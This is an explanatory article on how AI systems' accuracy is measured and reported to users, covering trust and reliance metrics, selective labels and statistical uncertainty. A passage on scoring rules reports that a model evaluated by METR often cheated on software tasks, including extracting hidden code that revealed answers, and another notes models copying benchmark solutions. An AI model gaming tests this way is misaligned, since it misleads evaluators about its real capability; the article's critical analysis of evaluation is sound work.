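# Reporting an AI system's performance to its users: track records, comparisons with earlier outputs and periodic reports

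## What a performance report tells a user, and what it is meant to change

A performance report tells the users of an AI system how well it has done on a set of past cases. It can be as short as one percentage on a screen or as long as a monthly summary with charts. People who take advice from such systems, for example about a skin mark or a loan applicant, often cannot check an answer when they need it, so they have to judge the source instead. According to *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), they have little to go on: the accuracy figure that comes with the system, their own few observations of it in use, and what they know about the subject. A performance report supplies the accuracy figure and can add to the user's own observations.

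Performance reporting comes in three main forms. The simplest is a track record, which lists or summarizes the system's past answers and whether they proved right. A plant-identification app might show that botanists confirmed 870 of the last 1,000 names it gave. The second form compares the present answer with earlier ones. A weather app might show today's forecast for Saturday next to the ones it gave on Wednesday and Thursday. If the forecast has changed from rain to sun, the user can see at once that it is unstable, but she has to wait until Saturday to learn which version was right. The third form is a periodic report, which arrives at regular intervals and covers a stated period. A budgeting app could send a monthly note with the number of payments it sorted into categories and the number its user had to move.

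Researchers have run many experiments on accuracy figures but few on anything resembling the monthly note. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that most measure behaviour one interaction at a time. How a person's use of a system develops over weeks or months, which a periodic report would have to influence, has been studied little.

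### Confidence scores, explanations and benchmark tables

Users also see three other kinds of information that resemble a performance report. The first is a confidence score, a number that the system attaches to a single answer ("oak, 93%"). It is an estimate about an answer that nobody has checked yet, whereas a performance report covers answers that have been checked. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) point out in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that overall accuracy gives little idea of whether any particular answer is right, and that raw confidence scores can be badly calibrated, so that answers marked 90% are right much less often than that.

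A model's error rate and its confidence score can work together. In an experiment reported in *Why not both?* (2023), participants predicted whether a figure was above or below 100,000 with a model's help. When they felt unsure and the model's confidence was high, those who saw only the confidence score switched to the model's answer 60% of the time. Those who also knew that the model had been right in 91% of the cases where it gave that answer switched 89% of the time. The paper suggests that the error rate shows users how far to believe the confidence score, but calls for further studies before anyone relies on this.

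An explanation gives reasons for an answer, such as the lobed leaf that points to oak. Some of the literature also counts accuracy figures as explanation. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), for example, deliberately uses a broad definition of explainable AI. It sorts the explanations that lay people can follow into those based on features, examples and rules, and adds a fourth group of "supplementary information" that covers performance, input, output and the data set. Accuracy figures and reasons still give a user different information, since a system can offer a persuasive reason for a wrong answer, and one with an excellent record may offer no reasons at all.

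A benchmark table lists a developer's scores on fixed test sets and is mainly useful to other developers and to buyers comparing models. The test cases may look nothing like the user's, and Yin and colleagues warn that a model's performance after release can differ from its stated performance for this reason. A test score can still serve as a performance report when it reaches someone who is about to make a decision and concerns the task they face. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants read that the researchers had evaluated the model on a large data set of speed daters and that its predictions were correct for a certain percentage of them.

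### From the measurement to the decision

A performance report improves a user's decision only if every step in a chain succeeds. Someone has to measure the system's performance against ground truth, meaning the correct answers or actual outcomes. The figure then has to reach the user, she has to believe it and act on it, and her decision has to turn out better than it would have without the figure. A forager may doubt the plant app's 87% because the company that sells the app did the counting, or she may believe it and still pick what she would have picked anyway.

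Information about a model can also change what users believe about it without changing how often they follow it. Rechkemmer and Yin had participants make 40 predictions about speed dates with a model's help, and varied the model's confidence, its stated accuracy and the accuracy that participants observed. After each prediction, participants estimated how likely the model was to be right. The model's confidence affected these estimates but had no reliable effect on how often participants followed the model. Accuracy affected both. Measuring only belief would therefore have wrongly suggested that confidence had a reliable effect on decisions.

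In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggest different remedies depending on why a user chooses badly. If she is wrong about how often the system is right, showing her its accuracy on held-out data (cases kept back from training) may correct her belief. If she already has that belief right, another accuracy figure would not address the problem, which may lie in her motivation or in the display. For this case they suggest better incentives, clearer information, or a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they accept an answer.

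### Trust, reliance and how researchers count them

Trust is an attitude that is only loosely related to reliance, which is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the system and their tendency to follow its recommendation. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the system. People with less trust made more use of the underlying evidence. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People can also distrust a system but have no choice about using it, as Raees and Papangelis note.

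Observing reliance has its own limits. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the point about chat logs, which record what users write next and leave their beliefs and later decisions mostly out of sight. Experiments get round this by asking for an answer, showing the system's answer, and then letting the participant revise. Yin and colleagues define two measures on that design:

- The agreement fraction is the number of tasks on which the user's final answer matches the system's, divided by the number of all tasks.
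- The switch fraction counts only the tasks on which the user's first answer differed from the system's. It is the share of those on which she changed to the system's answer.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, regard switching to the AI's answer as a stricter measure than agreeing with it. Two people who both know that Paris is the capital of France will agree about it without either relying on the other.

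Neither fraction accounts for who was right. Measures of over-reliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right, do. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes when a user has committed to an answer that conflicts with the advice. If her answer is right, she can keep it or switch to a wrong one (over-reliance). If her answer is wrong, she can accept the correction or reject it (under-reliance). If she and the system agreed from the start, her behaviour can't be used to measure reliance.

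All of this assumes that the user starts with an answer of their own, which 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected. Someone who asks a chat assistant how to descale a kettle probably has no such answer, and *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) argues that the idea of an initial decision loses its relevance when people use AI as a primary source or to explore. Results reported as switch fractions can therefore be applied to chat assistants only with caution.

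### Following more and following better

Suppose a user and a system each answer the same 100 questions, which have two options each. The system gets 80 right and the user, working alone, gets 64. They agree on 60 questions and are both right on 52 of those. On the 40 where they disagree, the system is right 28 times and the user 12 times. If the user then sees the system's answers and can revise their own, their final score depends on which answer they choose for each of those 40 questions.

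| What the user does with the 40 disagreements | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Switch fraction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0% | 64 |
| Switches on half, at random | 14 | 6 | 50% | 72 |
| Switches on three quarters, at random | 21 | 9 | 75% | 76 |
| Always switches | 28 | 12 | 100% | 80 |
| Switches on 24 of the 28 and 4 of the 12 | 24 | 4 | 70% | 84 |

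A glowing performance report might lead a user who switches to the system's answer on half of the disputed questions to switch on three quarters of them. Her score would rise from 72 to 76, even though she would be no better at spotting the system's mistakes. The system is right on seven of every ten disputed questions and she is right on the other three, so every ten extra switches would bring seven corrections and three new errors. The number of right answers she abandons would rise from 6 to 9. If she were the more accurate of the two on those questions, the same report would lower her score. By switching more often at random, she could expect to reach at most 80, which is the system's score without her.

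The user in the last row switches less often than the user who switches three quarters of the time, but scores eight points higher. Her score of 84 is also higher than she or the system could get alone. She does better because she follows right advice more often than wrong advice. This ability is called discrimination, and the switch fraction doesn't measure it.

Following a system as often as it is right does not ensure that a user makes good decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is 66.7% accurate and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. If they reject only its wrong answers, their accuracy is 100%. If they reject only right answers, it is 33.3%. A report can also lead users to follow a system more often when its record doesn't justify doing so. *On Human Predictions with Explanations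 and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) found that stating a model's accuracy made people follow it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance on a task with two answers.

The same pattern appears in a large experiment on a different kind of display. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model advised them, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right on 75%. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, an explanation, or both. These displays were not performance reports, so the study doesn't directly show whether such reports work. It is useful here because it analyzes an apparent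 improvement in detail.

The study's main measure, "appropriate reliance", is the share of final decisions that were correct. It rose from 61.8% with the barest display to 66.9% with the fullest. With the fullest display, participants followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, against 67.8% with the barest) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, against 43.8%). The researchers could not statistically confirm a difference in overriding across the four displays, but the results show no sign of an improvement. For every percentage point gained in following right advice, participants lost almost nine tenths of a point in overriding wrong advice, which is close to what one would see if they had accepted more advice whether or not it was right. Because three quarters of the advice was right, accepting more of it increases the share of correct decisions. Accepting all of it would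 have brought that share to 75%.

### Dividing the loss

The usual way of counting over-reliance treats some sensible choices as mistakes. Suppose the user in the example has no idea about a disputed question, follows the system, and it turns out wrong. She over-relied by the definition above, even though her choice was sensible and she would be right to make it again. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual count outcome-graded and object that it judges people by luck. They prefer a strategy-graded measure, which counts reliance as appropriate when the user defers to a system she could expect to do better than herself.

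Guo and colleagues turn that idea into a measure. They define the reliance level as the probability that the user goes with the system's answer, given that it differs from her own:

γ = Pr[final answer = system's answer | system's answer ≠ user's answer]

This is the switch fraction, written as a probability. They then compare the user's actual score, B, with three others. The baseline, R∅, is the better of always following the system and always following oneself. The benchmark, R, is what a perfectly rational person would score if she saw the case and both answers and picked the better bet each time. Between R and B lies Rᵐ, the best score that a rational person could reach if she had to switch exactly as often as the actual user did. With Δ = R − R∅ as the unit,

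reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ  discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

The reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely, and the discrimination loss comes from switching on the wrong questions.

For the 100 questions, the baseline is 80. Assume, generously, that each question contains enough clues for a rational person to tell good advice from bad every time. The benchmark is then 92, since only the eight questions that both got wrong are out of reach, and Δ is 12. The user who switches on half of the disagreements scores 72, which is 20 below the benchmark. A rational person could have scored 84 with the same 20 switches, so 8 of the missing correct answers are reliance loss and 12 are discrimination loss. Switching on three quarters of the disagreements instead cuts reliance loss to 2 but raises discrimination loss to 14. The selective user has no reliance loss and a discrimination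 loss of 8. Dividing each loss by Δ gives the official figures.

If the questions contained no clues at all, a rational person would follow the system every time and score 80, and the whole shortfall of the user who switches on half would instead be reliance loss. Whether a user's discrimination counts as poor therefore depends on the clues the questions contained.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so a message meant to lower their overall reliance would not have addressed the main problem. In another experiment, participants predicted whether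 defendants would be re-arrested. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the system's lost less performance because of how often they relied on it, but slightly more because of which cases they relied on it for.

The remaining experiment, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, compared an accuracy figure with other kinds of help. Participants who saw the model's verdict with its accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw the verdict with a heatmap of telling words, and a smaller discrimination loss. This seems odd, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and so cannot show which ones are doubtful. Perhaps the variation came from the participants, who were surer of some reviews than of others and could weigh their own certainty against the figure. A record broken down by type of task could provide variation without relying on the user. The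 result deserves only modest weight, because the model outperformed people so consistently that Guo and colleagues judged the experiment poorly suited to showing what the two could achieve together.

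## How a performance figure is measured

A provider that reports on a working system has to measure its accuracy, whereas researchers who study how people react to an accuracy figure can choose the figure they show. Measuring accuracy takes four steps: choosing the cases to count, finding the ground truth for each, scoring the answers by a set rule, and stating how uncertain the result is. A mistake at any step changes the reported result, and a user who reads "87%" can't tell that one was made.

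A performance figure depends partly on which cases are counted. The provider of a plant-identification app could count every name the app gave last month, a random sample of those names, or its answers on a fixed set of test photographs. Test photographs may be sharper than the ones users take. If every name counts, someone who photographs the same oak ten times is counted ten times. A random sample of real requests, with at most one from each user, avoids both problems. The provider should draw the sample before anyone looks at the answers, because people may be tempted to drop embarrassing cases afterwards.

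### Four sources of correct answers

Next, the provider needs something to score the answers against. The usual sources differ in speed, price and the kinds of error they tend to introduce.

| Source of ground truth | Delay | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes (it rained, the borrower repaid) | Days to years | Low if someone records the outcome anyway | Some outcomes never come to light, and luck affects the rest |
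| Expert review | Hours to weeks | High for each case | Experts disagree, or share a blind spot |
| User ratings and corrections | Seconds to days | Low for the provider, some effort for the user | Users can't check everything, and those who respond may be unusual |
| Grading by another model | Seconds | Low | The grader may share the system's mistakes or reward a confident style |

Later outcomes are closest to what the user cares about, but they can arrive too late to be useful. A five-year record of loan predictions describes a system that is at least five years old, which the provider has probably replaced.

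Experts and grading models are faster, but they make mistakes of their own. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the system is right with probability a, and the grader is wrong with probability e, independently of the system. The grader will mark the system as correct with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a grader is wrong 10% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the system's, a system that is right 90% of the time scores only 82%, and a perfect system scores 90%. If the grader and the system tend to make the same mistakes, the score can be too high. A grader that made exactly the system's mistakes would give it 100%. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when the grader is another language model, because both may have learned from much the same text. A sensible precaution is to have experts check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, say 200 out of 5,000, and publish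 how often they disagreed with it.

### What asking for corrections does to users

User corrections are easy to collect, but collecting them may change what users think of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 photographs. One group corrected every mistake by deleting or adding boxes, and believed the system would learn from this between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong. After each round, everyone estimated the system's accuracy.

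The people who corrected mistakes gave lower estimates and reported less trust, even when the system improved from round to round. The researchers suspect that the effort of fixing a mistake makes the mistake easier to remember. However, the two groups also differed in that only the people who made corrections thought the system was learning.

A follow-up by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated the two by adding the missing combinations and keeping accuracy at 80% throughout. Among its 107 participants, believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. The effect of making corrections was no longer clear either. The p-value for estimated accuracy was 0.050, reported as not significant, and there was no significant difference in trust. However, people who made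 corrections viewed the system's change over time less favorably. According to the abstract, corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which goes beyond these results. Two of the four groups consisted of participants from the 2020 experiment, so this was not an independent replication.

The 2026 paper adds two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, in which a system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced its choice. Correcting the system's output had no detectable effect on people's estimates of its accuracy or their trust in it. The researchers think this is because people can reasonably disagree about which five words are most important, but not about whether a photograph contains a face. However, they did not directly vary how subjective the task was, and the tasks differed in other ways.

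The evidence that corrections damage a system's reputation consists of one clear result and a weak follow-up. In all these experiments, people had to give feedback, which is optional in most products. The 2026 paper found more consistently that people see trends that aren't there. Participants thought that the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, though both were right 80% of the time in every round. Counting a system's correct answers is therefore a better way to tell whether it has improved than asking its users.

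### Advice with no single right answer

Many requests have no single correct answer. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a week of dinners for £60, without nuts, could be happy with thousands of different menus. The provider can still check whether a menu stays within the budget, contains no nuts and has realistic cooking times. It can also show people two menus without saying which system wrote them and ask which they prefer.

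Each of these checks measures something narrower than whether the advice is good, so the report should specify what was measured. Reporting "kept to the budget in 94 of 100 menus" as "94% accurate" would be misleading. A preference figure is also limited because it is relative. If 70% of people prefer the new version's menus to the old version's, both sets of menus could still be bad.

Advice about a choice is also hard to evaluate. If an assistant recommends one of two jobs and the user takes it and likes it, nobody finds out how much she would have liked the other.

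### When the decision determines what anyone learns

In many settings, people can find out whether the advice was right only if they make one of the two possible decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate performs only if it hires her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) introduces it with these two examples and bail.

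*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, uses a mathematical model to show that the problem can mislead even a careful person. In the model, a doctor sees a series of patients. For each one, she has her own impression and a machine's recommendation on whether to do a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is, so she starts with a probability that it is. She learns whether the machine was right, and updates that probability by Bayes' rule, only if she does the biopsy.

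Whether the doctor comes to believe that the machine is better than she is depends on how she picks patients for biopsy and on how common the disease is. If she uses only her own judgment, she biopsies some patients the machine flagged as having the disease and some it cleared, and in the long run she finds out the truth. If she always follows the machine, she biopsies only the patients it flagged. Each confirmed case then raises her opinion of the machine, and each clean biopsy lowers it. When the disease is rare enough, the clean biopsies outweigh the confirmed cases and she concludes that the machine is worse than she is, even if it is better. When the disease is common enough, she can make the opposite mistake.

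A doctor who weighs both opinions can also go wrong. If the machine is better but the disease is rare, her belief swings back and forth forever, and she keeps overruling the machine from time to time. If the machine is worse and the disease is common, she may settle on the belief that it is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, notes that people usually attribute such overruling to mistrust of machines. The doctor in the model has no such mistrust, but she is an idealization, and the paper's theorems don't show how often real doctors end up in her position.

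A track record drawn from the same biopsies has the same flaw. Suppose a system gives advice on 1,000 skin marks, of which 50 are cancerous. Its advice counts as correct if it recommends a biopsy for a cancerous mark or advises against one for a harmless mark. The doctor skips 20 of the recommended biopsies because she rightly judges those marks harmless. She also biopsies 20 marks against the system's advice, 4 of which turn out to be cancerous.

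| System's advice | All marks | Advice correct | Marks biopsied | Advice correct among those biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 120 | 45 (37.5%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| Leave alone | 880 | 875 (99.4%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 120 | 61 (51%) |

The system is right 92% of the time, but its recorded accuracy is 51%. Advice to biopsy enters the record only if the doctor follows it, so it looks better than it is, because she has already rejected 20 of its mistakes. Advice to leave a mark alone enters only if she overrides it. Since she checks the marks that worry her, this advice looks worse than it is. The overall figure is far too low because the record omits nearly all of the system's correct "leave alone" answers.

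The cleanest remedy is to find out what happened in a random sample of cases, regardless of what the system advised or the doctor did. A clinic wouldn't biopsy harmless-looking marks just to make a figure more accurate, but it could call back 100 of those patients a year later.

If this is impossible, statisticians can give more weight to checked cases that resemble the unchecked ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such corrections often fail for selective labels, even if the data include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if the doctor never biopsies small pale marks, there are no checked ones to give more weight to. Often the data don't include everything that influenced the decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026)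 notes that a judge may have seen things that nobody recorded.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) showed how badly this can distort a medical model's track record. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among patients who had the examination, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting who would need a stent or bypass. Among patients who didn't, they scored worse than chance, 0.381 to 0.478, at predicting who would suffer a major cardiac event within 30 days.

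The two sets of scores are for different outcomes, so the size of the drop means little. The reversal is harder to dismiss, and Schubert and colleagues have a plausible explanation for it. Doctors send someone with a normal-looking ECG for an invasive test only when something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model can learn this association as if it held for patients in general. In a simulation, weighting prevented the reversal when it used both the ECG and the information hidden from the model, but not when it used the ECG alone.

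Two other remedies use disagreement or agreement among the people who make the decisions. If several doctors see similar patients, one may biopsy a mark that another would leave, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses such differences to recover some of the missing information. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a way of combining expert agreement with observed outcomes, in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline where outcomes are known only for the calls that are followed up. Models trained this way did best in all but one of the simulated situations. However, experts can agree and still be wrong, and a prejudice they all share would be recorded as correct.

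### How the scoring rule can decide the figure

Even when the correct answers are known for certain, somebody has to decide what counts as success. In the skin example, a system that labelled all 1,000 marks "leave alone" would be right 950 times. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the other system's 92%, although it would miss every cancer. If the score were the share of cancers found, it would get 0% and the other system 90%. Somebody also has to decide how to score unanswered questions. An assistant that answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 81 right is 81% accurate if unanswered questions count as failures and 90% accurate if they are left out.

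In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

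| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding the answer key. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement, and a report that gave only one of them, without the rule behind it, would give readers false confidence.

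### When the test itself is faulty

The answers that a test counts as correct can also be wrong, or require things the question never mentioned. Programming benchmarks are a recent example. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised against using a popular set of programming tasks because it was contaminated, meaning that test material had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, instead. By July it had audited SWE-bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

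The tasks come from real software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that many were too strict, too vague or misleading. In a forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer who had separately audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. The post says some tests accept a solution only if it uses the same class names as the original code, which a model could match only by guessing or from memory.

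Suppose that 30% of the tasks reject every honest solution. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks would then score 56%, and no model could score above 70% with honest solutions alone. A higher score would suggest that the model had seen the solutions. The Decoder also reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. This calculation is simplified, because a faulty task can also accept wrong solutions.

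### How uncertain the figure is

A figure from a sample needs a margin of error. If a system gets a share p of n cases right, a common 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 16 right answers out of 20, this gives roughly 58% to 92%. On a task with two possible answers, the system could be little better than a coin toss, or it could be excellent. With 160 out of 200 the interval shrinks to 74% to 85%, and with 1,600 out of 2,000 to 78% to 82%. Ten times as many cases make the interval only about three times narrower. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty questions from one user about one garden provide less information than fifty questions from fifty users.

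The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for errors from the earlier steps. The 61 correct answers among the 120 biopsies give an interval of 42% to 60%, far below the true 92%. More biopsies chosen in the same way would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

Detecting a change takes far more cases than most people would guess. To compare accuracy p₁ in one period with p₂ in the next, using different cases each time, the number needed in each period is approximately

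n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% requires n to be about 900 cases in each period. A rise from 80% to 90% requires about 200, and a rise from 80% to 82% about 6,000.

A provider needs fewer cases if it runs the old and new versions on the same ones, because only cases where one version is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If the new version corrects 10% of the answers and introduces errors in another 5%, about 470 cases are enough to detect the same rise from 80% to 85%. An individual user usually can't run this test. Someone who asks an assistant 40 questions a month would need nearly two years of questions before the change and nearly two more after it, so a monthly report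 based on their questions alone could not reliably show a five-point improvement.

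## Showing one overall accuracy figure

Most experiments on performance reports have summarized everything a system does in a single percentage, such as "87% accurate". In the main ones, which date from 2019 to 2023, a model that was simple by today's standards chose between two answers, such as "genuine" or "fake" for a hotel review. These experiments are good evidence of how people treat a percentage, but they don't establish whether people treat it the same way when it accompanies a chat assistant's answer, which may include a persuasive argument.

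### Stated accuracy before and after experience

Yin and colleagues ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one of the two people wanted to see the other again. They knew that person's age, field of study, preferences in a partner and rating of the date. After each of 40 predictions, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. They never learned whether any single prediction was right, but after the first 20 a screen showed their own accuracy so far and the model's.

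The screen let the researchers study both stated accuracy, which participants read in the instructions, and observed accuracy, which came from the cases they had just worked on. In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the instructions put the model's accuracy at 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. Everyone then saw the same predictions, of which 80% were right, so any difference between these groups had to come from the stated figure. The stated figures were true, because the researchers had trained four models that had those accuracies on held-out data, and they used 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions.

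Before the feedback screen, people switched to the model's answer more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction (η² = 0.061), a modest share because people differ greatly in how readily they take advice. After the screen, it accounted for only 1.4%. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference, but the researchers caution that a doctor making a life-or-death decision might behave differently.

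The second experiment, with 757 people, repeated the procedure with a model that got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. After a perfect first half, people still followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. After the model got 55% right in the first half, the stated figure no longer made a detectable difference.

The two versions of this experiment used different dates, so comparing them couldn't show the effect of observed accuracy alone. The third experiment isolated that effect by showing 1,042 participants a model that got 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right, followed by 20 predictions that were the same for everyone. Participants followed the last 20 predictions more often when the model had been more accurate in the first 20, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

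| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Model's accuracy on the feedback screen | Did stated accuracy still affect switching after the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but much less than before |
| Second | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Only at 100% |
| Third | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

The second and third experiments gave different results at 55%. The researchers suspect this is because the stated figures were further apart in the third (50% and 90%, instead of 60% and 90%), which made a small effect easier to detect. If so, poor performance in practice weakens the influence of a stated figure but doesn't entirely remove it.

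### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate found out halfway through that it had got only 80% right. Surprisingly, their final answers agreed with the model's slightly more often in the second half than in the first, as happened in every other group.

Yin and colleagues explored three explanations. People might compare the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, but then the groups with the high stated figures should have followed it less. The other two explanations are that people compare their own accuracy with the model's stated accuracy, or with its observed accuracy. To separate these two, the researchers looked at 176 people whose own score fell between the model's stated and observed accuracy. Someone who scored 70%, for example, had beaten a stated accuracy of 60% but not the 80% the model had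 just achieved.

These participants tended to follow the model more after the feedback screen. Among those who had read that the model was 60% accurate, the switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points with flat pay and by 11 with a bonus. The results favour the idea that people compare their own score with the model's observed score. Such a comparison would also explain why participants in every group followed the model more, since only 68 of the 1,994 did at least as well as the model in the first half.

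The second experiment produced an exception. Some participants scored below 55% and saw a model with a stated accuracy of 90% get 55% right. Although the model outscored them, they did not detectably follow it more. Perhaps their disappointment with the model offset the effect of being outscored.

This analysis is suggestive at best. Everyone saw the feedback screen, so there is no comparison group, and participants may have grown used to the model by the second half. The third experiment shows that the model's score on the screen matters, but the participant's own score always appeared beside it, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depended on seeing the two together.

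### Twenty cases against a large test

The experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin described earlier used the same speed-dating task and allows a more direct comparison of stated and observed accuracy. The researchers divided 1,224 people into eight groups, one for each combination of stated accuracy (60% or 90%), observed accuracy on the first 20 predictions (55% or 95%), and the model's confidence scores (all between 0.5 and 0.8, or all between 0.8 and 1). In the second half, all groups saw the same 20 predictions, of which 16 were right.

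Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on whether people switched to the model's answer in that second half. For the switch fraction, Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals) was 0.75 for observed accuracy and 0.19 for stated accuracy. The comparison slightly favours observed accuracy, because its two levels were 40 percentage points apart and those of stated accuracy only 30, but its effect was still about three times as large per percentage point. A high stated accuracy increased switching only when the model had also done well in the first half.

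Participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment had good reason to put so much weight on 20 cases, although the researchers think this could be a mistake because a small sample may misrepresent the model. A model that was truly 90% accurate on these dates would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about six times in 100,000, so anyone who sees this happen has strong reason to think that the 90% figure doesn't apply to the cases in front of them.

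The worry is more serious when the two figures are closer. A model that is truly 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer right out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a user who sees such a score learns very little from it. If she then starts ignoring the model, she is reacting mostly to bad luck. The experiment doesn't show how people behave in this more ordinary case, because the researchers chose extreme accuracy levels to produce clear effects. A provider that shows users a running score would still do well to print the number of cases beside it.

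### Whether people understand the percentage

When people respond weakly to a stated accuracy figure, it may be because they don't know what to make of a percentage. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* offers some support for this in its fake-review experiments. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who judged 20 hotel reviews each. Participants were right 51.1% of the time without help, which is about what guessing would achieve, 61.9% when they saw the model's verdict, and 74.6% when they also saw a statement that the model was about 87% accurate. The statement was true, and people who could barely do the task themselves were right to act on it, though they would have done better still by accepting every verdict.

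Lai and Tan then kept the model the same but told participants that its accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed it only a little less as the figure fell. Even at 50%, they followed it more than people who had seen no figure. Simply seeing a number seems to have made the verdict look more credible. Other irrelevant details, such as randomly highlighted words in the review, also made people follow the model more.

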